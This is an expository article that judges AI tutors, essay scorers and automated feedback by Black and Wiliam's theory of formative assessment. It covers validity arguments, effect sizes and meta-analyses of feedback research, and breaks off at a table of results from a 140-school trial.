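# Judging AI tutors and automated feedback by Black and Wiliam's theory of formative assessment

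## Formative assessment and automated feedback: the background

Formative assessment means gathering evidence of what students can do and using it to decide the next steps in teaching or learning. Teachers do this when they ask a question in class or read homework before planning the next lesson. Software now does some of this too, by scoring essays, commenting on drafts, offering hints and talking students through problems. Researchers usually judge these programs by comparing their output with that of human experts. The British education researchers Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam developed a theory of formative assessment that leads to a different test.

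A small case shows why the difference matters. A student hands in an essay arguing that the school day should start later. The teacher gives it 4 out of 6. A scoring program, which has no access to the teacher's mark, also gives it 4. On this essay the program agrees with the expert perfectly. The student looks at the 4, has no idea what kept it from being a 5, and writes the next essay in the same way. The program's score was accurate and the student learned nothing from it. (The teacher's 4, on its own, would have done no better.)

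The problem predates the software. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, Sadler (1989) started from the "common but puzzling observation" that students often improve little even when their teachers judge their work accurately and regularly. Sadler called information that leads to no change "dangling data". A mark in a record book is dangling data if nobody who sees it can change anything. So is a grade that reduces a whole judgement to one symbol, because the student cannot recover the reasons behind it.

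### Two uses of evidence

Formative assessment is usually contrasted with summative assessment, which uses evidence to judge what a student has achieved or is likely to achieve. Wiliam (2014), in *Formative assessment and contingency in the regulation of learning processes*, argues that "formative" and "summative" describe the conclusions people draw from evidence, and that one test can support both kinds. In his view, classifying the tests themselves, with quizzes as formative and final exams as summative, is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for saying that a thing has a property it cannot have.

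Suppose a class takes a test on fractions. The teacher enters the marks in the end-of-term report, which is a summative use of the test. The teacher then rereads the papers and notices that half the class added the numerators and added the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 came out as 2/5. Starting the next lesson with that mistake is a formative use of the same papers. Students can do something similar. In *Developing the theory of formative assessment*, Black and Wiliam (2009) point out that an exam paper also shows students what a subject values, and that students can plan their revision around it.

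One test can serve both uses, but it may not serve both well. Wiliam thinks tests designed for summative conclusions are generally poorly suited to formative ones, because it is easier to say where a student stands than what the student should do next. A teacher can also know what a student should do next without knowing exactly what the student misunderstands. For example, the teacher may be unable to tell which of two misunderstandings caused a wrong answer, but know that the same exercise would clear up either.

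There has been plenty of pressure to ignore the gap. In *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, Brookhart and DePascale (2025) write that teachers, parents and officials have wanted for decades to use every test to help with teaching, because they reasoned that a test which shows what students have learned must also have implications for what they should learn next. Brookhart and DePascale report that attempts to get diagnostic information from large-scale tests have mostly failed. It is easy, and just as risky, to assume that an accurate essay scorer can also show what a student should learn next.

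The two uses also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, separate computer-based tests that support "consequential" decisions, such as admission, graduation or a professional licence, from those that guide teaching. A single consequential decision can change a person's life and is often hard to reverse. A single teaching decision matters less, and a teacher who picks the wrong exercise can pick another the next day. This is some reason to tolerate more error in a formative tool, provided that somebody can notice the error. The argument doesn't apply to a tool that misreads the same kind of work every day with nobody checking.

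### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms "formative" and "summative" in 1967 to describe two roles of curriculum evaluation. Formative evaluation helped to improve a curriculum still under development, and summative evaluation helped administrators decide whether the finished product was worth adopting. Two years later the psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to students. He had in mind brief tests that teachers and students would use "as aids in the learning process", and he thought they would work better if teachers kept them separate from grading. Wiliam recounts that for some time afterwards, formative assessment mostly meant formal tests that teachers used to plan what came next.

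In 1983 Arkalgud Ramaprasad defined feedback as information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level "which is used to alter the gap in some way". By this definition, a thermometer reading becomes feedback only when a thermostat or a person uses it to change the temperature. Sadler applied the definition to education and concluded that students must be able to judge their own work while they are producing it if they are to manage without a teacher.

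According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The Assessment Reform Group*, the group, made up of British scholars who wanted research to inform assessment policy, asked Black and Wiliam in 1996 to review the literature on formative assessment, with money from the Foundation. They followed up reference lists and went through 76 journals issue by issue. Their review appeared in 1998 and reported large gains in learning. A booklet, *Inside the Black Box*, presented the findings to teachers.

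The review lacked a theory, as Black and Wiliam later said. Their work with teachers had produced a list of five promising activities: sharing the criteria for success, classroom questioning, marking with comments only, peer- and self-assessment, and the formative use of summative tests. These seemed to belong together, but nobody had explained how, or could say whether the list was complete. Black and Wiliam tried to fix that in their 2009 article. Black, who had trained as a physicist, died on 16 March 2026, according to King's College London's *Professor Paul Black OBE (1930–2026)* (2026). The theory is still in use. In the current edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Brookhart and DePascale adopt its definition of formative assessment, which depends on whether evidence leads to better-founded decisions, though they add that no definition is accepted across the whole field.

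### Three processes, three agents, five strategies

The theory's framework is a grid. The columns are three processes, which Black and Wiliam credit to Ramaprasad: establishing where learners are going, where they are now, and how to get them there. The rows are the people who can carry out these processes, namely the teacher, the student's peers and the learner. Wiliam had worked out the grid with Leahy, Lyon and Thompson in 2005. It has nine cells but only five strategies, because some strategies span several cells. For example, the teacher, peers and learner all have to understand the goal. The classroom examples below draw on Wiliam and on Brookhart and DePascale.

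| Strategy | Process | Who acts | Classroom example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying and sharing learning intentions and criteria for success | Where the learner is going | Teacher, peers and learner | The class compares a weak, a middling and a strong essay, then writes a checklist for its own |
| Engineering discussions and tasks that elicit evidence of understanding | Where the learner is now | Teacher | Midway through a lesson the teacher asks a planned "hinge-point" question, and decides how to go on after seeing the answers |
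| Providing feedback that moves learners forward | How to get there | Teacher | The teacher tells a student that the trouble starts when fractions need simplifying, and sets time aside to work on it |
| Activating students as instructional resources for one another | Where the learner is now; how to get there | Peers | Students give each other "two stars and a wish": two strengths and one suggestion |
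| Activating students as the owners of their own learning | Where the learner is now; how to get there | Learner | A student stops halfway through a draft and checks its organisation against a rubric |

Teacher feedback, which most people picture when they hear "formative assessment", occupies one of the five rows. Brookhart and DePascale regard the top row as the foundation for the rest, because comments, questions and self-checks all refer back to a goal. The program could also have told the student with the 4, "Develop your counterargument." That advice might be correct, but it wouldn't help a student who has never seen a developed counterargument and doesn't know why an essay needs one.

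Wiliam acknowledges a weakness in the grid, which is that some of its strategies reach well beyond assessment. For example, "activating students as instructional resources for one another" could cover nearly any group work. He addresses this by counting only what happens at "moments of contingency", when the next step depends on what the student has just shown. Such a moment may last seconds, as when a teacher follows up an odd answer, or stretch overnight, as when a teacher reads the slips that students filled in at the end of one lesson and replans the next.

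Under this restriction, software can teach without doing formative assessment. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis clearly to anyone who asks is teaching, possibly very well, but it is not doing formative assessment if it would have given the same explanation whatever the student had written.

### The kinds of automated system

Automated feedback is any score, comment, hint or reply that software produces in response to student work. Feedback systems differ considerably in the input they take and in who can use the result.

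Essay scorers have the longest history. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces them to Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page described in 1966. It measured surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation, and used linear regression to predict the score that human raters would give. Later systems, such as *e-rater* and *IntelliMetric*, used more linguistic features and machine learning, but developers still fitted them to essays that people had already scored, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing. A large language model can score an essay from written instructions, without being fitted to scored essays first. All of these systems produce a score, which is usually used by an examiner, an admissions officer or a teacher filling in a gradebook. Students may see the score, but as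 the opening case shows, they can't do much with it.

Programs for automated writing feedback also take in an essay, but they return feedback that a student could use to revise it. For example, *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (2025) presents a dataset for developing such programs. It pairs each learner's essay with a grade from A to D on criteria such as coherence, lexical richness and correctness, a comment in ordinary language on each criterion, and the sentences in which the learner made errors. The student is the main person who acts on this feedback, by rewriting the essay, but a teacher might also read thirty sets of comments and find that the whole class needs a lesson on paragraphing.

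Rule-based tutoring systems assess each step of a student's work as the student enters it. Their designers break a task such as solving an equation into steps, and write rules for correct moves and for common wrong ones. If a student who is solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from the left side only, a rule for that error can trigger a hint about treating both sides alike. The system also marks the step right or wrong and often selects the next problem. Both the student and the system therefore act on the evidence, the student by trying the step again and the system by deciding what instruction comes next. However, a rule-based tutor can diagnose only the errors its designers thought of.

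A tutor that runs on a large language model has no such list. It takes in whatever the student types, along with the conversation so far and, often, the problem and some instructions from a teacher or developer. Its reply might be a question, a hint, an explanation or the complete answer. The student acts on it within seconds, often with no teacher watching. These exchanges create far more moments of contingency than one teacher could create with thirty students. The tutor can also give away the solution just when the student needs to think, and it may reply differently to two students who make the same mistake.

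The boundaries between these kinds have blurred, since one language model can score an essay, comment on it and then discuss it with its author, depending on the instructions. The technology has also never been limited to one use of evidence. According to Bennett and colleagues, the infrastructure for secure computer-based testing grew out of a University of Illinois system for computer-assisted instruction. Control Data Corporation developed that system commercially and, around 1978, used it to offer what was probably the first supervised computer test for a consequential decision, which was licensing in the securities industry.

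### Effect size

Studies of whether a tool or teaching method improves learning usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.

Suppose that one group of students practises with an AI tutor and a similar group practises without it. Both then take the same test. The tutor group averages 74 marks and the comparison group 70, and the standard deviation is 10 marks. Then

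effect size = (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4

If the marks follow a bell curve, an average student in the tutor group did better than about 66 out of 100 students in the comparison group. If the tutor had no effect, the figure would be 50.

Dividing by the spread allows researchers to compare studies that used different tests, such as one marked out of 100 and another out of 30. It also makes the effect size depend partly on who took part. If the students had been more alike to begin with, with a standard deviation of 5, the same four-mark gain would have produced an effect size of 0.8. In a very mixed group with a standard deviation of 20, it would have produced 0.2. The effect size depends just as much on what the test measured. An effect of 0.4 on essays that students revised with the tool open in front of them does not show how well the same students would write without it.

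## Turning the definition into questions for an evaluation

In 2009, Black and Wiliam defined classroom practice as formative to the extent that teachers, learners or their peers elicit, interpret and use evidence about student achievement to make decisions about the next steps in instruction that are "likely to be ..." than the ones they would have made without the evidence. When software does part of this work, something can go wrong with nearly every part of the definition.

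### The definition, clause by clause

Eliciting evidence means giving students a task or question that lets them show what they can do. Wiliam recommends starting from the decision and collecting the evidence that bears on it, rather than collecting data first and looking for a use later. For example, a teacher deciding whether a class is ready to move on from counterarguments needs to see the students attempt some. A program that reports spelling errors, sentence length and vocabulary for thirty essays produces a lot of data, but very little of it helps with that decision.

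The evidence is easy to misinterpret. Black and Wiliam retell a story about a teacher who asked a class what "infinity" might mean. Billy, a boy with serious behaviour problems, said he thought it was the back of a cereal box, and the teacher told him not to be silly. But it was a good answer, because Billy had noticed that the picture on the box showed a man holding the same box, which showed a man holding the same box, and so on. A program that compared his words with a model answer would probably have marked it wrong too.

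Ordinary mistakes can also have several possible causes. Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, distinguishes slips (careless errors) from misconceptions and gaps in knowledge. A student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 might have been rushing, might believe that this is how fractions add, or might never have met common denominators. A slip needs a quick pointer, a gap needs teaching, and a misconception can take much longer to correct. Bennett treats any explanation of an error as a "formative hypothesis", which the teacher can test by asking the student to explain, setting similar problems or looking at earlier work. An AI tutor could do the same in under a minute, but only if it asks the student questions before explaining the error.

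Black and Wiliam separate this diagnostic step from the prognostic step of choosing the best response. A tool can get the diagnosis right and still respond badly, for example by sending a page of theory to a student who needs practice.

Black and Wiliam's definition includes teachers, learners and peers as users of the evidence, but not software. Yet a tutoring program that selects the next problem is making a next-step decision, and it seems reasonable to hold that decision to the same standard as a teacher's. An evaluator who extends the theory this way has to find out who or what made each decision. If a program recommends an exercise and the teacher assigns it without looking at it, the program made the decision.

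"Instruction" here covers any activity intended to create learning, so a student's decision to reread a chapter counts. In a footnote, Black and Wiliam define learning as an increase in capacities caused by experience. This definition matters for AI tools because a chatbot that rewrites a student's weak paragraphs improves the essay but may leave the student's capacities unchanged.

The last part of the definition compares decisions made with the evidence to those people would have made without it. A teacher with no essay tool would often still have skimmed the essays and formed a rough impression, so the tool's evidence has to improve on that impression.

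### Moments of contingency

Black and Wiliam call a moment of contingency synchronous if the response comes during the activity, as in a conversation with a tutor, and asynchronous if it comes later, as with comments on an essay. A teacher can check a program's essay comments for mistakes before handing them back, but can't check each line of thirty simultaneous conversations before students see it.

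A lesson can be full of questions but have little contingency. Black and Wiliam describe a common pattern in which the teacher asks students to supply a missing word and answers "Almost" or "Nearly" until somebody does. The teacher is listening for the correct answer and learns little about how the students are thinking. An AI tutor that replies "Not quite, try again" to every wrong answer works in much the same way. Its reply depends on what the student typed, so there is some contingency, but a student who slipped gets the same reply as one with a misconception. A useful question for an evaluation is therefore which differences in students' work change the tool's response.

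### Why the definition turns on decisions

Black and Wiliam considered two other criteria for calling an assessment formative. One was whether people gathered the evidence in order to help students learn. They rejected this because an assessment would then qualify even if nobody used the evidence. The criterion would also be useless for judging software, since nearly every developer of an AI tutor can say the product is meant to help.

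The other was actual learning gains, which would make assessment formative only if it led to changes that improved learning beyond what would otherwise have happened. Black and Wiliam thought this too strict, because learning is unpredictable. A well-chosen exercise can fail with a particular student on a particular day, and it would be odd to conclude that the teacher hadn't been doing formative assessment. They also thought that nobody could apply the test in practice, because it requires knowing what the same student would have learned without the exercise, which nobody can observe.

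A definition based on decisions avoids both problems, but "likely to be better" doesn't specify who judges the likelihood or on what grounds. Two experienced teachers can look at the same draft and disagree about what the writer should do next. The definition includes no procedure for settling such disagreements, so an evaluation needs its own.

### Four test cases

The essay program's score of 4 out of 6 was accurate but not formative, because nobody used it to make a decision. Suppose instead that the teacher had looked at the class's scores, considered an extra lesson on counterarguments and decided that the class could go on as planned. The teacher would then have used the scores to make a decision, though an observer would have seen nothing change. A log showing that the teacher opened the report and assigned no new work is consistent with both cases, so an evaluator would have to ask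 the teacher which one happened.

A comment that confirms what a student already planned can also be formative. Suppose a student suspects that the second argument in a draft needs an example and plans to add one, and the program then recommends the same thing. The decision doesn't change, but it is now better founded. An evaluation that credits only changes of plan would miss this. But if the program tells every student to add an example, its comment is no evidence about this essay, and the decision is no better founded than before.

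The hint that gives away the answer is the hardest of the four. A student is stuck on 3*x* + 5 = 20, and the tutor replies that subtracting 5 gives 3*x* = 15, so *x* is 5. The tutor elicited evidence, interpreted it correctly and used it. The definition alone doesn't settle whether its decision was likely to be better for the student's learning than the alternative, because that depends on what this student needed. A complete example may be the right next step for a student who has never seen such an equation solved, but it probably isn't for one who needed only a small hint. Black and Wiliam write that "the teacher cannot do the learning for the learner", and that under pressure from high-stakes tests teachers often behave as if they could.

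The student types 5 and the system marks it correct, but after such a hint, that answer no longer shows what the student can do. If the system counts it as a success and moves on to harder equations, it bases that decision on unreliable evidence too.

Finally, a teacher may use evidence from one class to teach the next. If last year's students kept adding denominators, for example, the teacher might open the topic with that mistake this year. Researchers disagree about whether formative assessment has to benefit the students who supplied the evidence. Wiliam thinks it need not, but points out that the teacher makes an "inferential leap" by assuming that the new class has the old class's difficulties. Developers make the same leap when they adjust a tutor using last year's conversations. The adjustment may be formative for future students, but it doesn't help the students whose mistakes prompted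 it. A short question at the start of the topic would show whether the new students have the same difficulties.

### Validity and efficacy

Bennett, a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, argues that anyone who calls formative assessment effective needs to make two arguments. The validity argument supports the conclusions drawn about students and the adjustments to instruction based on them. The efficacy argument supports the claim that using the assessment improves learning and instruction.

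Evidence for the validity argument could show that different observers draw similar conclusions from the same work, that those conclusions agree with a more thorough assessment of the same skill, and that different observers would make similar adjustments. For essay scorers, studies of score agreement usually provide something like the first kind of evidence, but they don't test whether raters would make similar adjustments. Raters who agree that an essay deserves a 4 may still disagree about what its author should practise.

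The efficacy argument needs a theory of action, an account of the parts of an assessment and how they are supposed to work together to produce the intended results. Bennett would then look for evidence that people used the assessment as designed, that the intermediate steps took place (for instance, students acted on the feedback), and that students improved more than others who did something else.

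Bennett places the validity argument inside the efficacy argument because he treats efficacy as a claim about the mechanism as well as the result. Students must learn more because somebody acted on sound conclusions about their work. Students who use an AI tutor for a term might do better on an unaided test than similar students without it. But if the tutor diagnosed mistakes no better than chance, and its users simply practised for twenty more minutes a day, the efficacy argument fails, because the gain didn't come from sound conclusions about their work. A school whose students already practise that much could buy the tutor and see no improvement.

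Bennett notes that the efficacy argument could instead be part of a broader validity argument, as it is for the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The choice makes little difference, since both arguments need evidence. Bennett asks for data from a reasonably representative subset of users, which the developer of a tool used in thousands of classrooms could manage without every school having to collect it.

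### The chain of inferences

In Kane's approach to validation, an evaluator breaks these arguments down by writing out every inference that leads from a student's performance to a conclusion or decision, then checks whether evidence supports each one. Kane and Saskia Wools apply this approach to classrooms in a 2019 collection edited by Brookhart and McMillan. They distinguish a measurement perspective, which concerns the accuracy of results, from a functional perspective, which concerns whether an assessment achieves its purpose. They argue that the functional perspective should come first in classrooms, where accuracy matters mainly because wrong conclusions are unlikely to help with planning lessons.

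Broader conclusions need more evidence. A careful reading of the essay is enough to check a comment like "Your third paragraph doesn't support your main claim." But "You have trouble organising an argument" is a claim about the student, and needs evidence from several essays. Feedback programs can go from the first kind of claim to the second in a single sentence.

Hopster-den Otter, Wools and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for the Validation of Embedded Formative Assessment*, extended Kane's chain to cover what people do with results. They illustrated it with an online arithmetic test that gave feedback to primary school teachers and pupils. For a pupil who takes a test on adding fractions, the seven inferences might run as follows:

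1. **Evaluation:** the pupil's answers justify the score of 3 out of 10.
2. **Generalisation:** the pupil would do about as badly on other sums of this kind, or on another day.
3. **Extrapolation:** the pupil also has trouble with fractions outside the test, such as when halving a recipe.
4. **Decision:** the score falls below a cut-off, so the report flags common denominators as a topic to work on.
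5. **Judgement:** the teacher relates the report to what else is known about the pupil, and agrees.
6. **Action:** the teacher spends ten minutes with the pupil on common denominators.
7. **Consequence:** the pupil learns to add fractions.

The report can be right at every step up to the fourth and still achieve nothing, because the teacher misunderstands it or does not have ten minutes to spare. Hopster-den Otter's dissertation, *Formative assessment design* (2019), starts from the finding that teachers struggle to understand and use evidence from assessment instruments. It concludes that these instruments should describe current performance in detail (misconceptions, for example), describe the desired performance, and give directions for follow-up. A score alone gives a rough indication of current performance but leaves out the desired performance and the follow-up. The dissertation also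 found that showing teachers the margin of error in a result changed their decisions, though some teachers misunderstood what the margin meant.

In *VAST*, van Haastrecht, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2023) suggest that evaluators of digital tools draw a diagram before collecting evidence, showing what the student, the teacher and the software each do, in order. The evaluator then links every inference to at least one of those actions, and every important inference about use to something a user does. If a developer says that teachers will adapt their lessons, but the diagram never shows a teacher looking at the results, the evaluator has found a gap without testing any students. They tried the method on a cybersecurity application for small businesses, so its value for school software is still debatable.

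A seven-step chain suits a test that ends in a report, but it fits a conversation less well because a teacher or tutor may observe, interpret and respond within seconds. In *An Argument-Based Framework for Validating Formative Assessment in the Classroom*, Gu (2021) keeps evaluation and generalisation, adds explanation alongside extrapolation, and combines everything to do with use into one final inference, utilisation.

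In Gu's example of a reading lesson, the teacher watches three groups and sees that they are having trouble (evaluation). The teacher concludes that many students can't understand this type of text (generalisation), decides that they lack vocabulary (explanation), and tells them to memorise 50 words a week (utilisation). The explanation is wrong, so even if the students learn the words, the real reading problem will remain. An observer who checked only whether the teacher had noticed the difficulty, or whether the students had done their homework, would miss this error.

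Gu calls validity necessary but insufficient for effectiveness, and says that invalid formative assessment "will definitely not be effective". This is too strong, because a teacher can misdiagnose a student and still happen to choose an exercise that helps, particularly when the same exercise suits several difficulties. But such luck gives no reason to expect the next decision to be good, which matters for a tool that makes thousands of these decisions.

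Explanation is also the easiest link to overlook in a tutor built on a large language model. Gu's teacher could say "vocabulary" when asked what was wrong, but a tutor's reply may contain advice and no diagnosis. An evaluator then has to infer the diagnosis from the advice or judge the advice by itself.

### Does an evaluator need proof of learning?

Black and Wiliam's definition lets us call a teacher's decision formative on the day the teacher makes it, whatever happens afterwards, so it doesn't require proof that students learned more. A school deciding whether to pay for an AI tutor does want such proof, because it is judging what generally happens when many students use the tool, rather than whether a particular decision was formative.

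Their objection about the missing alternative applies to the individual case. For any one student,

effect of the tool = score with the tool − score without it

and only one of the two scores ever exists. If Amina used the tutor and got 74 marks, nobody can find out what she would have got without it. For a group, there is a way round this. Researchers can take 200 students and assign half of them at random to use the tutor. Because chance alone decided who got it, the two halves should be similar on average in ability, motivation and everything else, and the half without the tutor shows roughly how the other half would have done. So

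average effect ≈ average score with the tool − average score without it

If the averages are 74 and 70, the estimated average effect is four marks, with some uncertainty because the groups will never match perfectly. The tutor's effect on Amina is still unknown, because it might have raised every score by four marks, or raised half of them by twelve and lowered the other half by four.

An estimate of this kind helps test whether decisions were "likely" to be better, as the definition requires. One student's failure to improve doesn't show that a decision was bad, but if hundreds of students follow a tutor's advice and learn no more than others, it is hard to maintain that the advice was likely to be better. Strictly, the definition compares decisions made with the evidence to decisions made without it. A trial could come close to this comparison by giving two groups the same software and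 practice time, with hints that respond to the student's work for one group and hints in a fixed order for the other. A trial that compares the tutor with no tutor can help a school decide whether to buy it, but doesn't show whether the use of evidence made the difference.

### From links to questions

Kane and Wools advise evaluators to look for what might be wrong with an argument and to give its most doubtful parts the most attention. For a well-studied essay scorer, doubt may begin only with how people use the score, but for a new AI tutor it may begin earlier, with whether the tutor interpreted the student correctly.

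| Link | Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting evidence | Does the task let students show what the decision depends on? | A comparison of the task with the learning goal; observation of students at work | Students can succeed without the skill, or fail for unrelated reasons |
| Evaluation | Does the system read this piece of work correctly? | Independent expert readings; repeated runs on the same work | Readings change from run to run, or are less accurate for some groups of students |
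| Generalisation | Would other tasks or another day lead to the same conclusion? | Several pieces of work from each student | The system describes a lasting weakness after one mistake |
| Explanation and extrapolation | Has the system found the real difficulty, and does it appear outside the task? | Students' own explanations; follow-up questions; a more thorough assessment | Students fix what the system identified and still have the problem |
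| Decision | Does the suggested next step follow from the evidence, and is it likely to help? | Next steps that experts choose independently; the system's responses to contrasting pieces of work | Different difficulties get the same advice, or the system does the work for the student |
| Judgement and action | Do students and teachers understand the feedback and use it? | Interviews; revisions and next attempts; records of lesson changes | People ignore the feedback, misread it or copy it without thought |
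| Consequence | Do students learn more than they otherwise would, and for the reason the designers give? | Random assignment and an unaided test, with checks on the earlier links | The gain disappears without the tool, or extra practice explains it |
| Later decisions | Do teachers and students still judge work well themselves? | Their judgements of new work, made before they see the tool's | Teachers stop reading students' work, or students can't assess a draft without the tool |

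## How much evidence stands behind the theory

The better studies suggest that the effects of formative assessment vary a great deal and are smaller than advocates have often told schools. Those advocates have said that it raises achievement by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, but that figure has no sound basis, so a school has little reason to expect gains of that size from an AI tutor just because it follows the theory.

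### Where 0.4 to 0.7 came from

The range appears without a source in *Inside the Black Box*, the 1998 booklet for teachers. Later writers described it as the result of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. Bennett found no meta-analysis in the long review behind the booklet, and called the range "the educational equivalent of urban legend". In a section of the review headed "No Meta Analysis", Black and Wiliam wrote that at most about 20 quantitative studies of formative assessment as a whole were rigorous and comparable enough to consider, and that even these differed so much that a combined result would mean little.

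Briggs, Ruiz-Primo and colleagues (2012) write in *Meta-Analytic Methodology and Conclusions about the Efficacy of Formative Assessment* that the range relies heavily on a 1986 meta-analysis by Fuchs and Fuchs on special education. The range therefore had some research behind it, but it was never an average for ordinary classrooms.

The claimed gains grew as people repeated them. By 2006 the assessment expert Rick Stiggins was crediting the 1998 review with gains of half to a full standard deviation, and studies by Benjamin Bloom's students with gains of one to two. Bennett cites Robert Slavin's reply to the second claim. Slavin found that Bloom's largest effects came from brief, small, artificial experiments that also gave the experimental classes extra teaching time. In longer and larger studies, the effect was nearer 0.25 standard deviations on tests the experimenters had made, and there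 was no sign of a benefit on standardised tests.

Even the original range should have raised suspicion. Bennett calculates that it is roughly double what American children in upper primary and lower secondary grades usually gain on standardised tests in a school year.

### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback is the part of the theory with the most experiments behind it. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. However, in 38% of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who didn't. Chance variation between samples could not account for this.

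The average is a poor guide to what feedback does in school. Kluger and DeNisi included workplaces as well as classrooms, and measures as different as reading errors, reaction times and success at puzzles. According to CEBMa, the Center for Evidence-Based Management, they drew on 131 studies, so a typical study supplied four or five of the effects. Bennett adds that feedback helped much more on simple tasks than on complex ones and had no effect on transfer, meaning performance on tasks other than the one practised. Kluger and DeNisi called the evidence for any effect on learning "minimal at best".

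Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback sometimes hurts performance because it can draw people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. Whether the news is good or bad doesn't seem to matter much, since they found no average difference in effect between telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures.

Some advocates have concluded that the helpful feedback was the kind formative assessment recommends, such as comments on the task, and the harmful feedback was the kind it warns against, such as grades. Bennett thinks this has some support but is too simple, because the effect also depends on features of the task that researchers don't understand well. The argument also becomes circular if "formative" comes to mean "whatever worked", because then no experiment could count against the theory. Black and Wiliam's definition avoids this only if evaluators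 judge whether a decision was well founded before they see the results.

### Grades, comments and both together

The usual evidence against grades comes from the psychologist Ruth Butler. In *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler and Nisan (1986) randomly assigned nine sixth-grade classes, 261 pupils in all, to receive comments, grades or no feedback. The pupils worked on two interesting tasks in three sessions over two days, with feedback after the first two. In the last session, the comments and grades groups did about equally well on one task, and both did far better than the group with no feedback. On the other task, the comments group did better than both of the others.

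Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, compared the effects of grades, individual comments, and grades with comments on pupils in twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes. Pupils who received comments alone improved more than either of the other groups. Black and Wiliam interpret this to mean that a grade stops pupils from attending to the advice next to it and encourages them to compare themselves with others.

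Butler's result matters for software that prints a score above its comments, but it is limited evidence. According to the education magazine Kappan, Butler's grades ran from 40 to 99 and reflected pupils' standing among their classmates rather than what they had learned. A score of 4 out of 6 on a published rubric gives different information and might have a different effect. Butler also assigned whole classes, only a handful to each condition, so one unusually keen or unruly class could have shifted the result. The pupils were also doing short, enjoyable tasks, which are quite different from a term of essays.

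In 1958 Ellis Page, who later developed Project Essay Grade, reported that teachers' written comments improved students' later results. Krampen (1987) describes a survey of 12 attempts to replicate that finding, most of which did not confirm it. In Krampen's own experiment, the effect of a comment depended on the student's earlier performance, and the only lasting effects were on such things as test anxiety. These results don't refute Butler, who was asking a different question, but they give evaluators another reason not to assume that removing the score from a feedback program will make its comments work.

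### Pooling the classroom studies

In 2011 Neal Kingston and Brooke Nash tried to replace often-repeated claims about the size of formative assessment's effect with a proper estimate. They looked at more than 300 studies of formative assessment in schools and found only 13 with usable results. These yielded 42 effect sizes, with an average of 0.20.

*Erratum* (2015), published in the same journal, corrects the averages for individual subjects. Black had noticed that Kingston and Nash coded eight science studies as reading studies. The corrected average effects were 0.17 in mathematics, 0.19 in science and 0.32 in English, though the English figure came from only four effect sizes. The overall average stayed at about 0.20. *Erratum* also notes that many of the effect sizes came from a single 2004 article by Wiliam, Black and two colleagues. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on Black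 and Wiliam's own work.

Briggs and colleagues agreed that the hype had outrun the research, but they didn't accept 0.20 as a new baseline. One of their objections was that Kingston and Nash counted only studies that described themselves as formative assessment or "assessment for learning". These phrases became popular only around 2000, so the rule excluded earlier studies of the same practices under other names. They also knew of two studies that met the rules but were missing. One, on students assessing their own essays with a rubric, had an effect of 0.88. The other had effects of 0.63 in mathematics and −0.06 in biology. On the other side, Kingston and Nash had included a study with no control group. (Two of the critics, Ruiz-Primo and Furtak, had written it.)

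Another objection was that Kingston and Nash combined studies that had tested students beforehand with studies that hadn't. Briggs and colleagues showed how much students' starting points can matter by calculating the results of a randomised experiment with six pairs of teachers both with and without the earlier test scores. The formative assessment group did worse on average either way, but including the scores changed the average effect from −0.32 to −0.14, because that group had started out behind. For one pair of teachers, it raised the effect from 0.13 to 0.55.

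Students also tend to show larger gains on a final test that closely resembles what they practised, and Briggs and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the apparent advantage in English. McMillan, Venable and Varier reanalysed the same studies in *Studies of the Effect of Formative Assessment on Student Achievement* and also judged that some of Kingston and Nash's conclusions might not be credible.

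More recent reviews draw on more studies but haven't settled the matter. Sortwell, Trimble and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Meta-Analyses on the Impact of Formative Assessment*, examined 13 meta-analyses published between 2011 and 2023. The average effects ranged from almost nothing, for one method of teaching writing, to 0.93, for handheld or online systems that let a whole class answer a question at once. On a standard scale, Sortwell and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for nine of the meta-analyses, low for three and moderate for one. They found no harmful effects, but they were looking at averages, which can hide harm in individual studies, as Kluger and DeNisi's positive average did.

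One of those meta-analyses, *Formative Assessment and Writing* by Graham, Hebert and Harris, bears directly on the theory. It pooled experiments with students in grades 1 to 8. Feedback from adults improved the quality of students' writing by 0.87 standard deviations, feedback from classmates by 0.58 and self-assessment by 0.62. But when teachers only monitored students' progress in writing, there was no meaningful gain. The theory would predict this if the teachers collected evidence and then taught much as before, though the result doesn't show that they did.

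### A trial in 140 schools

The best single test is a randomised trial of Embedding Formative Assessment, a training programme that Wiliam designed with Siobhan Leahy. In *The Effect of Embedding Formative Assessment on Pupil Attainment* (2022), Anders, Foliano and colleagues randomly assigned 70 English secondary schools to the programme and 70 to carry on as usual. Teachers in the programme schools met every month for two years to discuss the five strategies, report on what they had tried and plan what to try next. They also observed one another's lessons. The outcome was pupils' results in GCSEs, the national exams taken at 16 and marked by outside examiners.

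| Outcome or group | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best eight subjects, all pupils (main result) | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| English | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Best eight subjects, lowest third by earlier attainment | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Best eight subjects, highest third by earlier attainment | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 |

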